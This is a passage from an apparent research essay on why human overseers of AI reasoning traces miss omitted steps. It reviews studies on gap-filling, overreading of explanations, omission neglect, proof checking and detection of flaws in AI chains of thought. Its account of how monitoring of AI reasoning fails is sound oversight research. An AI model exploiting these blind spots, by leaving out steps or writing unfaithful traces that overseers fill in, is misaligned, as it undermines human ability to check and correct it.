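Strickland and Keil showed that this can happen within seconds. Each of their participants watched six videos, about 30 seconds long, of someone kicking, throwing or hitting an object. Three of the videos cut the moment of contact or release, which lasted a little over a third of a second. After each video, participants saw 10 to 12 still pictures and said whether each had appeared in it. One picture always showed the moment of contact or release.

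The video continued differently for three groups of participants. The first group saw the ball in flight, which implied that someone had kicked it. The second saw something irrelevant, such as a person walking. The third saw the same footage as the first, but cut into four or five segments and played in reverse order.

| How the incomplete video continued | Falsely reported seeing the contact, original videos | Falsely reported seeing the contact, new videos |
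|---|---|---|
| The ball in flight | 74% | 55% |
| Something irrelevant | 51% | 28% |
| The segments in reverse order | 47% | 27% |

People fairly often said yes to a picture of a kick whatever they had watched, so the high figures in the top row overstate the effect. The implied cause added 23 to 28 percentage points. It had no such effect on other false pictures, such as one of the same person in different clothes, so those viewers weren't just saying yes more often to everything. The error also came quickly. Around 80% of people who had seen the ball in flight said they had seen the kick even when the contact picture came first in the series, about one second after the video ended.

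People's memory of the middle of the event depended on the footage that came after it. A correct final answer might affect memory of a trace in the same way that the flying ball affects memory of the video. An overseer who reads "She pays 12 dollars" and knows it is right could later believe that the trace showed the sums leading to it, even if it left them out. This is a guess, but a recognition test on traces could check it. Strickland and Keil leave open whether their viewers inferred the kick afterward or confused a prediction with something they had seen.

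One could compare all this to perceptual closure, the tendency to see a circle with a small break as a circle rather than a bent line. (The need for cognitive closure, a person's desire for a definite answer, is unrelated.) In *Event completion*, Murez and Strickland draw a similar comparison with the way we see a partly hidden object as whole. In the kicking videos, the mind fills in a part of an event that is hidden in time, much as it fills in parts of objects that are hidden in space. Boger and Strickland (2025) place event completion in a family of memory distortions that happen quickly and automatically.

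Filling in a text can be as quick and easy as completing a broken circle, but the two differ in at least three ways. First, someone looking at a broken circle can usually still point to the break, whereas many of Strickland and Keil's viewers said they had seen a picture that wasn't there. Second, the visible parts of the circle are enough to complete it, while readers have to know that picnics involve beer or that water puts out fires. Third, nearly everyone completes the circle in the same way, but two sensible readers can disagree about why Marvin bought the brooch. An overseer who finds a step obvious therefore can't assume that it came from the text or that a colleague would have supplied the same one.

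### Why knowing more can mean filling more

If readers fill gaps from what they know, experts should be able to fill more of them. *The Representation of Scripts in Memory* (Abbott, Black and Smith, 1985) describes readers filling gaps in stories with what psychologists call scripts, which are stereotyped knowledge of how common events such as a restaurant meal unfold. Specialists have similar knowledge of proofs or computer programs.

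The strongest evidence that gaps affect experts and novices differently comes from a 1996 study of school students by McNamara and colleagues. The students read a text about heart disease, in either a version that spelled out how its statements connected or one that left many of the connections out. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the explicit version, while those who knew more did better with the version with gaps, at least on tests of deeper understanding, such as solving problems or answering questions that required inferences. McNamara and colleagues argued that the gaps forced the more knowledgeable students to work out the missing connections themselves, and that doing so helped them learn.

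That helps students, because they are trying to understand the heart and it doesn't matter whether an idea came from the text or from them, but it matters a great deal for an overseer. The more an expert knows about a problem, the more easily they will turn a trace with gaps into a good argument in their head, and the better they will feel they understand it. However, the study measured learning, not whether students could find the gaps in the text. The knowledgeable students might have been best at finding them, since someone has to know how an argument should go to see that part of it is missing.

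Some gap-filling doesn't depend on expertise. According to *Causality and Continuity Close the Gaps in Event Representations*, people fill in missing moments of contact equally often in familiar and unfamiliar settings. An overseer working outside their own field can therefore still fill gaps, and may be more likely to fill them wrongly.

### What people read into explanations of AI decisions

In two studies, Yueqing Xuan and colleagues looked for this kind of error in people reading explanations of AI decisions. The explanations were mostly charts and came from much simpler systems than language models, but in both studies the researchers asked people about things the explanations left out.

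In the earlier one, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, to imagine a system that predicts whether someone is at high risk of a disease. Each person saw four kinds of explanation:

- a feature importance chart, with bars for how heavily the system relies on each factor overall;
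- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two factors vary;
- a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction, such as lower glucose and a lower body mass index (BMI);
- the structure of the system itself, as a tree diagram or an equation.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false, or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. For instance, after reading the counterfactual about glucose and BMI, participants judged whether those were the two factors that most influenced the prediction. The correct answer was "impossible to infer", because the two factors are part of the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a different factor could have influenced the prediction more.

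The paper gives a numerical accuracy on these unanswerable statements only for counterfactuals. The other three figures below are estimates calculated from the coefficients of its statistical model.

| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right that it didn't settle the other statement | Were people who overread it more confident than those who didn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | No reliable difference |
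| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | Yes |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | No reliable difference |
| System structure | 50% | about 27% | Yes |

With three possible answers, random guessing would have been right a third of the time, and people did worse than that for three of the four explanations. They could barely tell which statements the explanation settled. On these figures, they chose "cannot infer" for roughly 28% of the statements it didn't settle and roughly 19% of those it did. So a dislike of that answer, which they chose fewer than two times in eight questions, doesn't seem to be the whole reason for their low scores.

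Readers' confidence was little help in telling what an explanation had settled from what it had left open. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 72 for statements the explanation settled and 67 for those it didn't. The drop was statistically reliable for every kind of explanation except feature importance. For all four kinds, people who got the settled statement right were more confident than people who got it wrong. For the unsettled statement, however, people who read in something that wasn't there were more confident than those who didn't when the explanation covered feature importance or system structure. An overseer who relied on their own confidence would do reasonably well on what a text says but badly on what it leaves out.

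Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also the most misleading. They connect this to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand things better than they do. The evidence that easier explanations mislead more is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Only counterfactuals differed reliably from the other explanations on the unsettled statements. The explanation of the system's structure was the hardest to understand, but people weren't reliably better at seeing its limits than those of the feature importance chart. People who understood more of what the explanations showed were neither better nor worse at recognizing what the explanations left out.

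A simpler reason counterfactuals did better may be that people are more careful with an explanation that looks incomplete. Participants rated counterfactuals the least sufficiently detailed of the four. That would be a problem for traces, which can lose an essential step and still read smoothly.

### Inventing how an explanation works

The study of 200 people shows that they overread explanations but gives little evidence of how they do it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) reports interviews with nine people, none trained in machine learning, who talked through their reasoning for 70 to 90 minutes each. In the scenario, an AI system had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31, and he needed 50 to get a higher credit card limit.

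Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time. One was a feature importance chart for Alex alone, which showed how much each factor had raised or lowered his score. Another was a counterfactual. The third was an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, a set of curves showing how his score would change if one factor changed and the rest stayed the same. For each explanation, participants had to answer four questions, though no single explanation gave enough information to answer all four: which factors mattered most, whether a given factor had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change to reach 50.

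Participants mostly read the explanations correctly when they contained the answer. When an explanation didn't contain the answer, participants rarely said so. They made up a rule for how the explanation worked and used it to get an answer. All nine took the steepness or shape of an ICE curve as a sign of how important the factor was to Alex's score, and assumed that his curves would hold for other applicants. Seven assumed that the factors in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four saw in the importance chart that a factor had lowered the score, and took this to show which way the score would move if the factor changed.

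These rules have some basis, since a steep curve does mean that the score is sensitive to that factor. But Alex might already be at a point on the curve that does him no harm, in which case the factor did little to produce his score of 31. As with the broken shelf, people made an inference that would often be right and treated it as part of the explanation.

Xuan and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was a dashboard that showed all three explanations side by side, so every answer was on the screen. Participants tended to pick a favorite and use the others to confirm it. One identified the most important factors from the ICE curves, saw that the importance chart roughly matched, and took this as proof that the curves had been the right explanation to use. Another couldn't make sense of the importance chart and ignored it.

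Next, participants could ask a chatbot questions, and it answered with whichever explanation was suitable. They got the information but often kept the mistaken rule. One participant read an explanation of which factors mattered and still believed that the counterfactual showed this too, because the chatbot had never said that it didn't.

### Repairing the misreading

This failure suggested the design of the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks each question against a list of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says so and explains why. For an ICE curve, it might say that the curve shows how the score responds to changes in one factor, but not how much that factor contributed to the current score. The chatbot then produces an explanation that answers the question.

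The researchers tested it on 316 people, each working with either importance charts or ICE curves. About a third saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third used a reduced chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but offered no alternative, and the rest used the full version. All then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. Four could be answered from the explanation, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

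| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Told its limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Importance chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Importance chart, all ten questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| ICE curves, all ten questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

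On the answerable questions about ICE curves, the full Navigator improved accuracy by 13.4 percentage points over the explanation alone. It was not reliably better than the reduced chatbot on answerable questions of either kind. Some of the totals are inconsistent with the separate rows. For example, four questions at 67.6% and six at 28.7% average 44.3%, not the reported 49.3%. The separate rows are more reliable than the totals, and the effect in those rows is large.

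With the full Navigator, people also did better on the answerable questions, so their gain on the unanswerable ones did not come from learning to say "cannot tell" to everything. Telling people the limits produced only about half of that gain, or less. People learned more about what a chart couldn't show when they also saw an explanation that could show it, perhaps because the contrast made the limits clearer, or because they no longer needed to try to get an answer from the wrong chart.

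The effect may be smaller elsewhere. The instructions told chatbot users to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and those users spent five or six minutes longer on the study. The Navigator's list of limits included recurring mistakes from the interviews, and the test covered the same kinds of information. The larger experiment had no group that got the additional explanations without the warnings, so the evidence that these explanations fail on their own comes from nine people. Even with this help, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

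The groups didn't differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. But people who were told only about the importance chart's limits gave it lower ratings for sufficient detail than people who saw the chart alone. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the warnings made these people more aware of what the chart left out, though they didn't test this.

### From charts to reasoning traces

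People overread when they want to know something that the explanation doesn't contain, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to traces. In the larger experiment, 77.5% of the questions people put to the chatbots couldn't be answered from the explanation in front of them. Overseers are in a similar position when they want to know why the model gave its answer, because they can't tell even from the complete pens trace whether a professor's opinion in the prompt made the difference.

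The dashboard failure may also occur when overseers read chains of thought. An overseer who doubts their reading of a trace might check it against the model's final answer or a summary and feel reassured if it matches. But both come from the same model or from the trace itself, so a match is very weak evidence that the reading is correct.

Expert overseers might do better than these participants, who were nearly all laypeople. More educated participants in the 2023 study were slightly better at recognizing what an explanation left out, although a technical background made no reliable difference. But Xuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists widely misused tools for interpreting models.

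A more basic difference is that the participants answered direct questions, and some of their inventions may have been attempts to come up with an answer on the spot. An overseer reading a trace may never ask where the 16 dollars came from. These studies therefore show what people do once they want missing information, not how often they supply it unprompted. The timing and memory experiments are the better guide to how often that happens, but they used sentences and short videos.

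Gaps could also be harder to see in a trace than in a chart. A trace already has premises, steps and a conclusion, so the reader only needs to connect them, while reading an argument into a bar chart takes some effort. The explanations in the 2023 study were also guaranteed to be accurate, because the researchers took them directly from simple, transparent systems. Participants could misread them or read too much into them, but a correct reading gave them true information about the system. An overseer can read a trace correctly, without adding anything, and still be wrong about the model, because the trace may not be faithful.

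The Navigator's repair would be hard to copy for the same reason. The researchers could write down an ICE curve's limits in advance because they are the same for every applicant. A few limits also apply to every trace, such as that it can't rule out an omitted influence. But whether a reader is justified in assuming from the text that Ana is a member depends on the particular problem and trace, and somebody has to notice the question.

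## Whether readers notice a missing step

Overseers are unlikely to report a missing step in a trace if they fill it in themselves or read past it. An experiment that counts reports of missing steps therefore shows how often gaps go unreported, but not how often readers fill them in.

### Why an absence is hard to see

An overseer can catch an error in a trace by comparing it with the problem or with another part of the trace. For example, they can check a wrong total of 15 dollars for four packs against the price given in the problem, or spot that Ana is a member in one line and not in another. But if the trace leaves out the price of the packs, the overseer has nothing to compare. They have to know that a complete trace would include the price and notice that it is missing. An overseer who works out the missing step may also fail to notice that it was left out, because the argument now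 makes sense to them.

Even in simple visual tasks, people find a missing feature harder to spot than a present one. In experiments that Treisman and Souther published in 1985, people quickly found a circle with a line through it among plain circles, however many there were. When they had to find the one plain circle among circles with lines, each extra circle slowed them down.

In 1977, Ellen Markman tested whether children notice missing instructions. She asked first, second and third graders to help her improve the rules of a card game she was going to teach other children. Players turn over their top cards and see who has the "special card", and whoever has the most cards at the end wins. Her rules didn't explain what made a card special. She then asked a series of questions that gave the children chances to point out the problem. The first graders showed little sign of noticing it until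 they tried to play, while the third graders tended to notice earlier. Markman thought this was because the younger children hadn't run through the instructions in their heads.

Trying to follow the instructions helped the children notice the gap because nobody can guess what the special card is, so they got stuck. It would work less well in the 16-dollar example, since an adult who tried to follow the trace would do the missing sum and carry on.

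Children also overlook problems that are on the page. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, gave third to sixth graders essays that contradicted themselves, and even 12-year-olds accepted many of them. To notice a contradiction, a child has to remember both statements, draw any inferences that bring them into conflict, and compare the results. Markman concluded that the children could do all this but didn't do it spontaneously.

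### The illusion of knowing

Adults have similar trouble, even when they are looking for a problem. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, wrote texts in which neighboring sentences contradicted each other and asked readers to search for contradictions. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing when a reader missed the contradiction but rated their own comprehension as high. This happened more often when the contradiction came at the end of three paragraphs than at the end of one. This is a concern for overseers because the texts they read can run to many pages.

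The illusion was also more common when the wording presented the contradictory information as new. This seems to conflict with Hornby's experiment, in which people checked new information more carefully than given information. But Hornby's participants compared a sentence with a picture, while these readers compared a sentence with an earlier one. That difference might matter because, on Clark and Haviland's account, readers search their memory for a match to the given part of a sentence but not to the new part. A conflict in the new part would then be easier to miss.

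Glenberg and colleagues put contradictions in their texts rather than leaving out steps. A contradiction should be easier to catch because both halves are in the text, so we might expect the illusion to be at least as common when a step is missing. Their measure also doesn't show what the readers who missed the contradiction thought the text said.

*Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text* (1992) reports an experiment in which people read short contradictory paragraphs and then recalled them. Many failed to notice the contradiction. Some of them recalled only one of the two contradictory statements, or neither, while others explained the contradiction away, adding something to the text much as a reader does when filling in a missing step. The paper suggests that the readers who missed the contradiction held too firmly to their overall interpretation of the text or to what they already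 believed.

### Missing branches

In the best-known experiment on how people judge an incomplete explanation (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car won't start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the experiment's instructions and results. The diagram, called a fault tree, had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh labeled "All Other Problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

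Some people saw a tree with three of its six main branches missing. They gave "other" a far smaller share than people with the full tree gave to those three branches and "other" combined, so they did not fully allow for what was missing.

| Who saw the incomplete tree | Missing branches | Share they gave to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
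| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People assigned most of the missing branches' share of failures to the branches they could see. The first group of students attributed 43.2% of failures to the battery, compared with 26.4% among people with the full tree. In a second study, people with an incomplete tree also thought that cars would fail to start less often overall. An overseer might similarly underestimate how many ways a model could have gone wrong if the trace discusses only a few of them.

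Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, which seems a little harsh. Mechanics who saw the full tree gave "other" 6.0%, and removing the three branches should have added 38.1 points to that. It added 15.5, or 41% of the missing share, compared with 16% for students with the same branches missing. The groups of mechanics were very small (13 saw the full tree and 16 the incomplete one), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches, though they still didn't allow for them fully. Expertise therefore seems to help people notice what is missing, even if it also helps them fill it in.

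Some of this may not be oversight. The instructions called the branches on the tree "major" deficiencies, so a sensible reader might have concluded that anything left off was minor. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three possible explanations: people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the tree. An overseer could likewise assume that a model wrote down the considerations that mattered.

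Participants in this experiment could tell from a branch labeled "All Other Problems" that the tree was incomplete. Overseers lack this advantage because a trace has no equivalent line for omitted reasons.

Consumer researchers call this kind of insensitivity omission neglect. Since the early 1990s, David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and colleagues have studied how people judge products from partial descriptions. Someone who reads about only a few good features of a camera often forms as strong an opinion as someone who reads a full description. They could recognize that they don't know the battery life, but they don't think to ask about it. People notice missing features more readily if they know a lot about cameras or can compare the description with a fuller one.

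Omission neglect and gap-filling are different mistakes, although both can leave someone too sure of a judgment. A shopper who doesn't notice that the battery life is missing hasn't made up a figure for it. The overseer who wrongly approves Ana's discount may have assumed that she is a member, or may never have considered whether she is.

### How mathematicians check a proof

In 2005, Alcock and Weber gave 13 undergraduates an argument that the square root of *n* grows without limit as *n* increases, because each square root is bigger than the one before. The missing step is the principle that a sequence that keeps increasing must grow without limit, which is false. The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keeps increasing but never reaches 1. The argument's conclusion is true, so checking it wouldn't have helped the students find the flaw. Fewer than half of them rejected the argument, and only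 two did so for a legitimate mathematical reason.

To reject that argument, a reader has to state the missing principle and test it. Weber's *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008) describes eight mathematicians doing similar work as they judged supposed proofs. They supplied missing reasoning to test doubtful steps, sometimes by building a rigorous proof and sometimes by reasoning informally or trying an example. A step that holds in one or two examples could still be false, though, so even an expert who stops to check a gap may accept the step without full justification.

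In 2012, Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short supposed proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians moved back and forth more between consecutive lines, which Inglis and Alcock took as a sign that they were working out unstated reasons why one line followed from another. Later work suggests that students can learn to read more like the mathematicians by explaining each line to themselves.

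The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study sometimes disagreed about whether even a short proof was valid. Inglis and colleagues followed this up in 2013 by asking 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument about the integral of 1/*x*. The argument starts from the formula for integrating other powers of *x* and takes a limit, without justifying the exchange of the limit and the integral. About a quarter of the mathematicians called it valid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians. Those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

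The researchers then showed the people who had accepted the proof an objection that other mathematicians had raised, and most of them didn't change their minds. If they had overlooked the step, we would expect more of them to have changed their minds. They seem to have thought that a proof could leave the justification out. So a reader who doesn't report a missing step might have considered it and decided that it didn't matter.

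### What 800 people noticed in an AI's reasoning

Park and colleagues ran an experiment that comes much closer to the overseer's task. The 2026 version of *Critical or Compliant?* reports on 800 people in the US recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw one photograph with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally wrong. They then said whether they detected an error in the reasoning, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the response.

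The researchers started with 800 traces from a model instructed not to skip any critical step. They read them all and replaced any that had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. To make an omission, they used an AI judge to score how much the verdict depended on each sentence, removed a high-scoring sentence, and smoothed the surrounding text. To make a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence to negate its main claim. To make a fabrication, which the paper calls a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the photograph nor the description.

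About 100 people saw each combination of trace and verdict. The researchers counted a verdict as right if it matched the answer in the collection the situations came from.

| Trace | Reported an error, overall | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
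| Fabrication | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

About six in ten people who read a trace with a missing step reported no error, compared with about three in ten of those who read a trace with a contradiction. Fabrications were almost as easy to catch as contradictions, though people had to compare them with the photograph or the description.

Even 39.4% overstates how many people detected the omission, because 15.5% reported an error when the researchers hadn't introduced one. Some people will answer yes to almost any question, and some will object to a sound trace because they dislike its verdict.

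### Separating detection from suspicion

Signal detection theory distinguishes how well readers can tell flawed traces from sound ones and how readily they report errors in general. It assumes that each trace gives a reader an impression of how flawed it is, and that the reader reports an error if the impression is strong enough. Impressions vary, but flawed traces produce stronger ones on average than sound ones do. The difference between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). A d′ of 0 means that readers can't tell the two kinds of trace apart.

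To calculate it, we take the share of flawed traces in which readers reported an error (the hit rate) and the share of sound traces in which they did so (the false-alarm rate). We convert each to a z-score, which is its position on a standard bell curve, and subtract:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For omissions, z(39.4%) is −0.27 and z(15.5%) is −1.02, so d′ is about 0.75. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for fabrications.

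Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, a d′ of 0.75 for missing steps means that a reader shown two traces, one of them flawed, would pick the one with the missing step about 70% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They would pick a trace with a contradiction about 86% of the time and one with a fabrication about 85%. Readers could detect missing steps, but their sensitivity to them, measured by d′, was about half their sensitivity to the other errors. A general reluctance to report errors can't explain this difference, because all three figures use the same false-alarm rate.

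People reported an omission more often when the verdict was wrong (48%) than when it was right (31%), but they also reported errors in sound traces far more often (27% compared with 4%). For omissions, d′ is about 1.25 with a right verdict and 0.56 with a wrong one. On these figures, a wrong verdict made people more suspicious but no better at telling whether a step was missing. The comparison is shaky because the 4% rate represents only about four people. It is also debatable whether a trace that leads to a wrong verdict can be entirely sound, so some of the 27% may have been right to report an error.

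The calculation is also rough because each person judged only one trace, while researchers usually estimate d′ from one person's judgments of many items. Pooling people who differ in how readily they report an error usually makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical reader. This affects all three kinds of flaw, so it doesn't remove the difference between them.

### Confident wording and misplaced trust

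Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded. They wrote each trace in three versions: neutral, confident (with words like "definitely") and hedged (with words like "might"). People were less likely to report each kind of error when the wording was confident than when it was neutral. The drop was as much as 10 percentage points and was largest for omissions. Hedged wording made little difference. The three versions were almost the same length, so length doesn't explain the effect.

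Confident wording may have made readers worse at noticing flaws or less willing to object to anything. As with the wrong verdicts, telling which happened requires checking whether readers also raised fewer false alarms on sound traces. Either would be a problem for an overseer who reads summaries, because summaries can leave out the hedging in the raw trace.

People who miss an omission seem to keep trusting the model. When the verdict was right, average trust was 4.45 for sound traces, 3.72 for traces with a missing step and 3.10 for traces with a contradiction. The omission caused an extra 27% of readers to report an error, and the contradiction an extra 51%. Dividing the fall in trust by the extra reports gives about 2.7 points per extra report in both cases. We would expect this if readers who noticed the flaw lost a good deal of trust and everyone else lost none. Averages can't prove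 this, but they give no sign that people who missed the omission felt uneasy about the trace.

When the verdict was wrong, removing a step did not lower readers' trust or agreement. Trust was 1.98 without the step and 1.97 with it, and agreement was slightly higher without it, at 2.81 compared with 2.54. Readers mostly based both ratings on whether they accepted the verdict.

Park and colleagues measure misplaced trust as the share of people who reported no error but gave a score of 5 or more for agreement or trust. For omissions, this share was 42% when the verdict was right and 35% when it was wrong. For contradictions and fabrications, it ranged from 9% to 14%.

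These figures don't fit well with the rest of the results. When the verdict was right, 49% of people reported no error in a trace with a fabrication, but only 9% both reported no error and gave a high score. Average agreement across the whole group was 4.68, so the people who caught the fabrication must have agreed with the verdict more than those who missed it, which is hard to believe. The paper's margins of error are also too narrow for groups of about 100. Omissions very probably produced more misplaced trust, because people missed more of them, but the true difference may be smaller than reported.

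### How common are omissions?

Park and colleagues argue that omissions are both the flaw readers are worst at catching and the one models commit most often. They used an AI judge to label flaws in traces that models had produced normally, and put omissions at 56 to 68%. In the paper's 2025 version, which covered older models such as GPT-4o, the range for commercial models was 36 to 42%.

The 56 to 68% figure is probably the share of errors that were omissions, not the share of traces that lack an important step. In a separate check, the judge found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's traces, so 56 to 68% can't be a share of all that model's traces. If it is a share of errors and applies to GPT-5.2, then 13 to 16% of that model's traces had an omission.

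Even that may be far too high, because the judge made many false alarms. It reported an error in 20% of the traces that people had verified as sound, and it caught 79% of the omissions that the researchers had created. At those rates, it would flag about 23% of traces if only 5% had a missing step. When Park and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to stick to what it could see and to state its uncertainty, the judge flagged 19% of traces, slightly below its false-alarm rate. The percentages are also a little odd, because the paper gives 50 situations for each set of instructions, and neither 23% nor 19% of 50 is a whole number.

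Park and colleagues caution that the rates depend on the instructions, and they base their argument on omissions being the most common error. But false alarms could affect that ranking too. When they compared two AI judges, most of the disagreements were about whether a step was missing or merely implicit. If the judge's false alarms were mostly implicit steps marked as missing, they would inflate the count of omissions more than the counts of other errors. A low true rate of omissions would also fit the near-complete coverage that Emmons and colleagues found in traces on hard questions. The experiment gives good evidence that readers miss omissions, but the paper has much weaker evidence that models often make them.

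### What the unreported omissions could mean

Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating. For example, a trace might describe a photograph of a car parked without a permit in a space for disabled people and conclude that the driver did something wrong, without saying that someone who needs the space now can't use it. The verdict depends on that step, but nearly every adult would supply it. So although the removed sentences were chosen because they mattered to the verdict, readers may not have needed to see them. The main pattern held when borderline cases were left out, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody asked the participants whether the missing steps were obvious to them.

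Participants may have noticed more omissions than they reported, because they were asked whether they had found an error. Someone could notice a gap and still answer no because everything in the trace was true, whereas a contradiction or an invented detail is clearly an error. When Park and colleagues asked an AI judge a similar general question, it also missed most omissions, but it caught far more of them once they had defined the term. They didn't ask people the more specific question, so we don't know how much of the difference in detection between omissions and other errors would have remained.

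Moral judgments about photographs are also an unusual test of reasoning. The right verdict is whatever the collection's labelers agreed on, and it isn't always clear which steps a moral argument needs. In the pens problem, by contrast, anyone can check whether the trace accounts for the 16 dollars. Participants were members of the public who typically spent under seven minutes on the whole task, and the study didn't measure their expertise. A professional looking for a particular kind of misconduct might do better, as the mechanics did with the fault tree, though the mechanics still missed a lot.

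The biggest limitation for studying gap-filling is that nobody asked participants what they thought the trace contained. Someone who reported no error in the parking example might have remembered reading that a disabled driver would lose the space, agreed with the verdict and paid little attention to the argument, or noticed the gap and chosen not to report it. The 61% who didn't report an omission could include any mixture of these people.

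## Why an incomplete explanation can feel complete

Some of the people who reported no error in Park and colleagues' experiment may have relied on a feeling that the reasoning made sense. Getting that feeling takes much less work than following an argument. An overseer can skim the pens trace with the 16 dollars left out, feel sure they understand why Ana pays 12, and only discover that they can't explain it when a colleague asks. This overseer hasn't filled the gap, because they never followed the reasoning far enough to need the missing number.

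### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment in which participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such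 as cooking pasta) or film plots, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the result.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarizes four causes proposed by Rozenblit and Keil. People mistake a rough mental picture for a detailed one. They can name the main parts of a device and take this for knowing how the parts work. They get little practice at giving explanations. They also have no clear idea of what a full explanation would contain, whereas they can tell when they have named a country's capital. This last cause applies most directly to overseers, who also have no list of what a complete trace would include.

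Later researchers found the illusion in children and experts, and for topics such as voting and mental disorders. The size of the drop in self-rated understanding varies. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and rate all six again. The paper's test statistic implies a modest drop of about 0.3 standard deviations for the device they explained.

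The same experiments cast doubt on the usual account of why ratings fall, which is that explaining a zipper shows you what you don't know about zippers. Meyers and colleagues found that people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also reported knowing less about things they hadn't explained, such as how snow forms. Some of this drop could have come from asking twice, since people often give higher ratings the first time. But two further experiments included a group that gave both ratings without explaining anything, and explaining still lowered people's ratings of other topics. Trying to explain something seems to make people less confident in their knowledge generally. An overseer who becomes less confident after trying to explain a trace may therefore still not know which step is missing.

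*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that some of the illusion comes from people answering an easier question. "How does this work?" can be a request for instructions. Someone who can connect a phone to a wireless speaker knows how it works in that sense, even if they know nothing about radio waves. Overseers could make a similar substitution. When asked whether they understand why the model answered 12 dollars, they may instead check whether they understand why 12 dollars is right.

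### Someone else's explanation

The illusion of explanatory depth concerns people's beliefs about their own knowledge, while an overseer judges a text they didn't write and can reread. The zipper experiments therefore don't show that readers will overrate a trace.

Two papers give reasons to expect a similar effect in people reading chains of thought, though neither measures it there. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone has just explained the subject to them. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people who believe a source is authoritative can mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one.

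Not every incomplete explanation produces an illusion of understanding. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete, and asks whether this means scientists generally suffer from such illusions. An overseer who notices that the pens trace skips the 16 dollars, and decides the omission doesn't matter, has no illusion about the trace. They would have one if they believed they could explain how the trace gets to 12 dollars but couldn't.

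### Easy reading, empty reasons and wanting to be done

At least three other things can make an incomplete explanation seem good enough, and they don't require any mistaken belief about one's own knowledge.

People often treat the ease with which they take in information, called processing fluency, as evidence about the information itself. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge the easily read statements true. A chain of thought written in short, well-ordered sentences could gain credibility in the same way, whether or not it includes every step of the reasoning.

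Overseers who find a terse trace hard to read won't necessarily check it better. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people made fewer mistakes on trick questions printed in a font that was hard to read, but a much larger set of experiments, published in 2015, found no such benefit.

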